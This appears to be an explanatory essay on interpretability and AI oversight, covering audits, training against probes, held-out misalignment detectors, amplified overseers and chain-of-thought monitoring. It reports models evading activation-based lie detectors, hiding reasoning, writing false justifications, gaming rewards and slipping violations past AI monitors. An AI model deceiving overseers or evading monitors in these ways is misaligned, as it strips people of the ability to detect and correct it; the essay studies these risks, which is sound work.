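Although developers cannot see the last column, they can count their repairs. If the first inspection found 70 faults and they needed 200 repairs to get a clean result, many of the repairs must have created new faults.

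Even if every repair works, the 30 faults the tool missed remain, so a long list of findings is itself bad news. If a tool catches 70% of faults, 14 findings suggest that it missed about 6 more, but nobody knows what share the tool catches in a real system.

### Training a model to look right

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had given a similar warning in March 2018. Nearly all of its methods are differentiable, so a computer can calculate how each weight affects the display. Developers could therefore train a model directly on people's feedback about its reasons. But this would optimise the model to look right in the interface, and it might learn to fool them. The article noted that people had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another.

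This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Suppose one layer of the hiring model has two units, a and b. The model stores an applicant's age in a and uses it to calculate the score. The developers use a probe to read a, and add a penalty, λa², to the training loss. Training can lower the penalty by making the model ignore age, or by making it store age in b and use it from there. The second change leaves every score the same, but the probe no longer detects age. A deceptively aligned model would be a further problem, because it would have a reason to look for places the probe doesn't read.

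Later experiments support the warning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) reports that lie detectors that read a model's activations are reasonably accurate, but less reliable when the model has learned during training to evade them.

### Keeping the test out of training

One reply is to hold some tools back and use them only as a final test. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) supposed that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones would pass, and so would 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes would have a 50% chance of being aligned.

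That figure holds if the developer runs the test only at the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea. If the developer penalises failure during training, the chance probably stays near 10%. The example assumes that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while still misaligned, so training would find that change.

MacDermott compared this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, and the first person to walk past gets the translation from ChatGPT.

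The same reasoning suggests that a developer should start again when an audit finds many faults, whereas Olah described using an audit to decide what to repair. But only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer would need five or six complete training runs on average. Starting again also helps only if the developer changes the training method, because the same method would probably produce similar faults.

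The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If only 1% of ideas work, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing the test raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. If the tests' mistakes were independent, passing seven such tests would multiply the odds by 2⁷, from 1:99 to 128:99, which is a probability of about 56%. But tests that all read the same activations are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

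Readers of the post also objected that repeated attempts help only if alignment is neither so easy that many ideas will work nor so hard that almost none will. They added that developers use each result to decide what to try next, so even a final test slowly influences training. MacDermott accepted this but pointed out that ordinary machine learning has the same problem with held-out tests, where it is much milder than with direct training.

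*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argued that developers cannot neatly separate the two uses, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. Some measures are more useful in training, and others are more useful when held back for evaluation. Which measures developers hold back affects how well they can measure alignment afterwards and how much retraining will cost.

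The test's results also have to convince people. Shah had hoped that deception found inside a small model would be hard to dismiss. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* takes nearly the opposite view, that evidence from a model's internals probably won't persuade people to take strong and expensive actions. Discarding a finished model is one such action. Redwood Research still sees a use for internal detectors. Staff who trust them could change their own plans, and researchers could use them to study ways of removing misalignment, possibly including training against a detector if it were robust enough.

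### Does understanding speed up AI?

Engineers who understand their models may also be able to make them more powerful, which would leave less time to make them safe. Olah agreed that interpretability probably has this effect. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he thought the main question was whether engineers who use their understanding to design models can do better than automated search, in which a program tries out many designs.

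If researchers can use interpretability to design better models, AI progress will speed up, but the field will also move towards deliberate design, which Olah expected to help alignment significantly. If they can't, interpretability won't speed up progress, and developers can still use it for audits. The main downside therefore comes with one of the main benefits, and Olah was willing to bet that the benefit was larger.

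Relying on interpretability could fail if a little understanding is enough to build stronger models but not enough to make them safe. But evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so dangerous AI may not require it either. Developers have since built models as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without being able to interpret them fully. This suggests that rapid progress did not depend on interpretability, though interpretability may still have contributed.

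### Concepts that people lack

An inspector can find profit-seeking or deception inside a network only if something in the network corresponds to those concepts. If systems beyond human level use concepts alien to humans, as Olah expected, interpretability tools will become harder to use just as the systems become most dangerous.

Evan Hubinger's answer in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* was to rely on an "amplified overseer", a person helped by AI systems.

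Shah explained the idea behind this in his Future of Life Institute interview. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, AI assistants answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a faster assistant to imitate the group, and the person uses copies of it for the next round. If the first assistant has a capability of 4 on some scale, the group might reach 8 and the next assistant 7.

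This works only if each new assistant keeps the good intentions of the group it imitates, and Shah called ensuring that an open problem. Hard questions must also be divisible into small ones. Shah suggested that people who don't know differential geometry, working for ten minutes each, may not be able to divide up the last problem in a textbook on the subject. An alien concept could be just as hard to divide if nobody can understand it without holding all of it in mind at once.

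Developers already use a simpler kind of AI overseer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports research in which such monitoring could falter when the written reasoning was the main clue.

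Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a case from a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records there were. A plausible explanation may make a violation look acceptable. AISI also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. GPT-6.2 Astra read text rather than activations, so the result is only indirect evidence about the help Hubinger had in mind.

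### A broader attack, and the answers to it

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, questioned most of the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safe, including those in a list by Neel Nanda. He rejected the claims that interpretability would help people audit models for deception or predict what future systems would be like. He argued that researchers had so far mostly used it to explain results afterwards. He preferred pursuing each safety goal directly to expecting one field to serve them all, and he considered conceptual advances more urgent. He also warned that interpretability good enough to help with safety would probably help make AI more powerful.

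The researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good reason not to write off a young field, but it applies to other young fields too, so it doesn't show that interpretability deserves more effort than they do. The warning about more powerful AI is also a weak argument against interpretability in particular, because most methods for making AI do what people want also make it more useful.

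Results from 2025 and 2026 answer part of the criticism. The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests revealed behaviour that ordinary tests had missed, so it did more than explain a result afterwards. Auditing games for deception have so far had mixed results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved closer to Charbel-Raphaël's position when it began to judge its methods by their results on specific safety problems. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to that change because interpretability takes more resources than methods that treat the model as a black box, yet has to beat them on the same measures. On this view, the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay is equally critical of methods that put activations into words, because the resulting descriptions can include thoughts the model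 never had.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on a Stanford website, responds to the view that AI is engineering and analysis is overrated. It accepts that people may reasonably be cautious about investing in any one line of interpretability research, but suggests that even those who would rather just improve models should hope others are trying to understand those models.

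### Written reasoning as a second window

After 2019, developers trained language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This gave overseers a second way to look for bad intentions, because they could read the reasoning instead of decoding activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors include Shah and Nanda, called this monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety.

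OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful as long as it lets an overseer identify what matters, such as whether an action will cause harm. Reading this reasoning has already helped researchers catch models that were gaming their training rewards.

A model's written reasoning can still omit what influenced its answer. Exame reports that in April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava complicates the first result, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models,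 more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint were rated faithful by other measures.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (March 2026) describes an OpenAI-led study in which researchers told 13 models to alter their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. On a later OpenAI test with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI is now investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations. Shah's warning would apply to these alternatives too if developers trained models against them.

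In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned, in a report that Taylor summarised, that much oversight rests on foundations likely to erode. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. An overseer who reads only the model's text can't see this reasoning.

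The institute also found that recent models are better at omitting particular content when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
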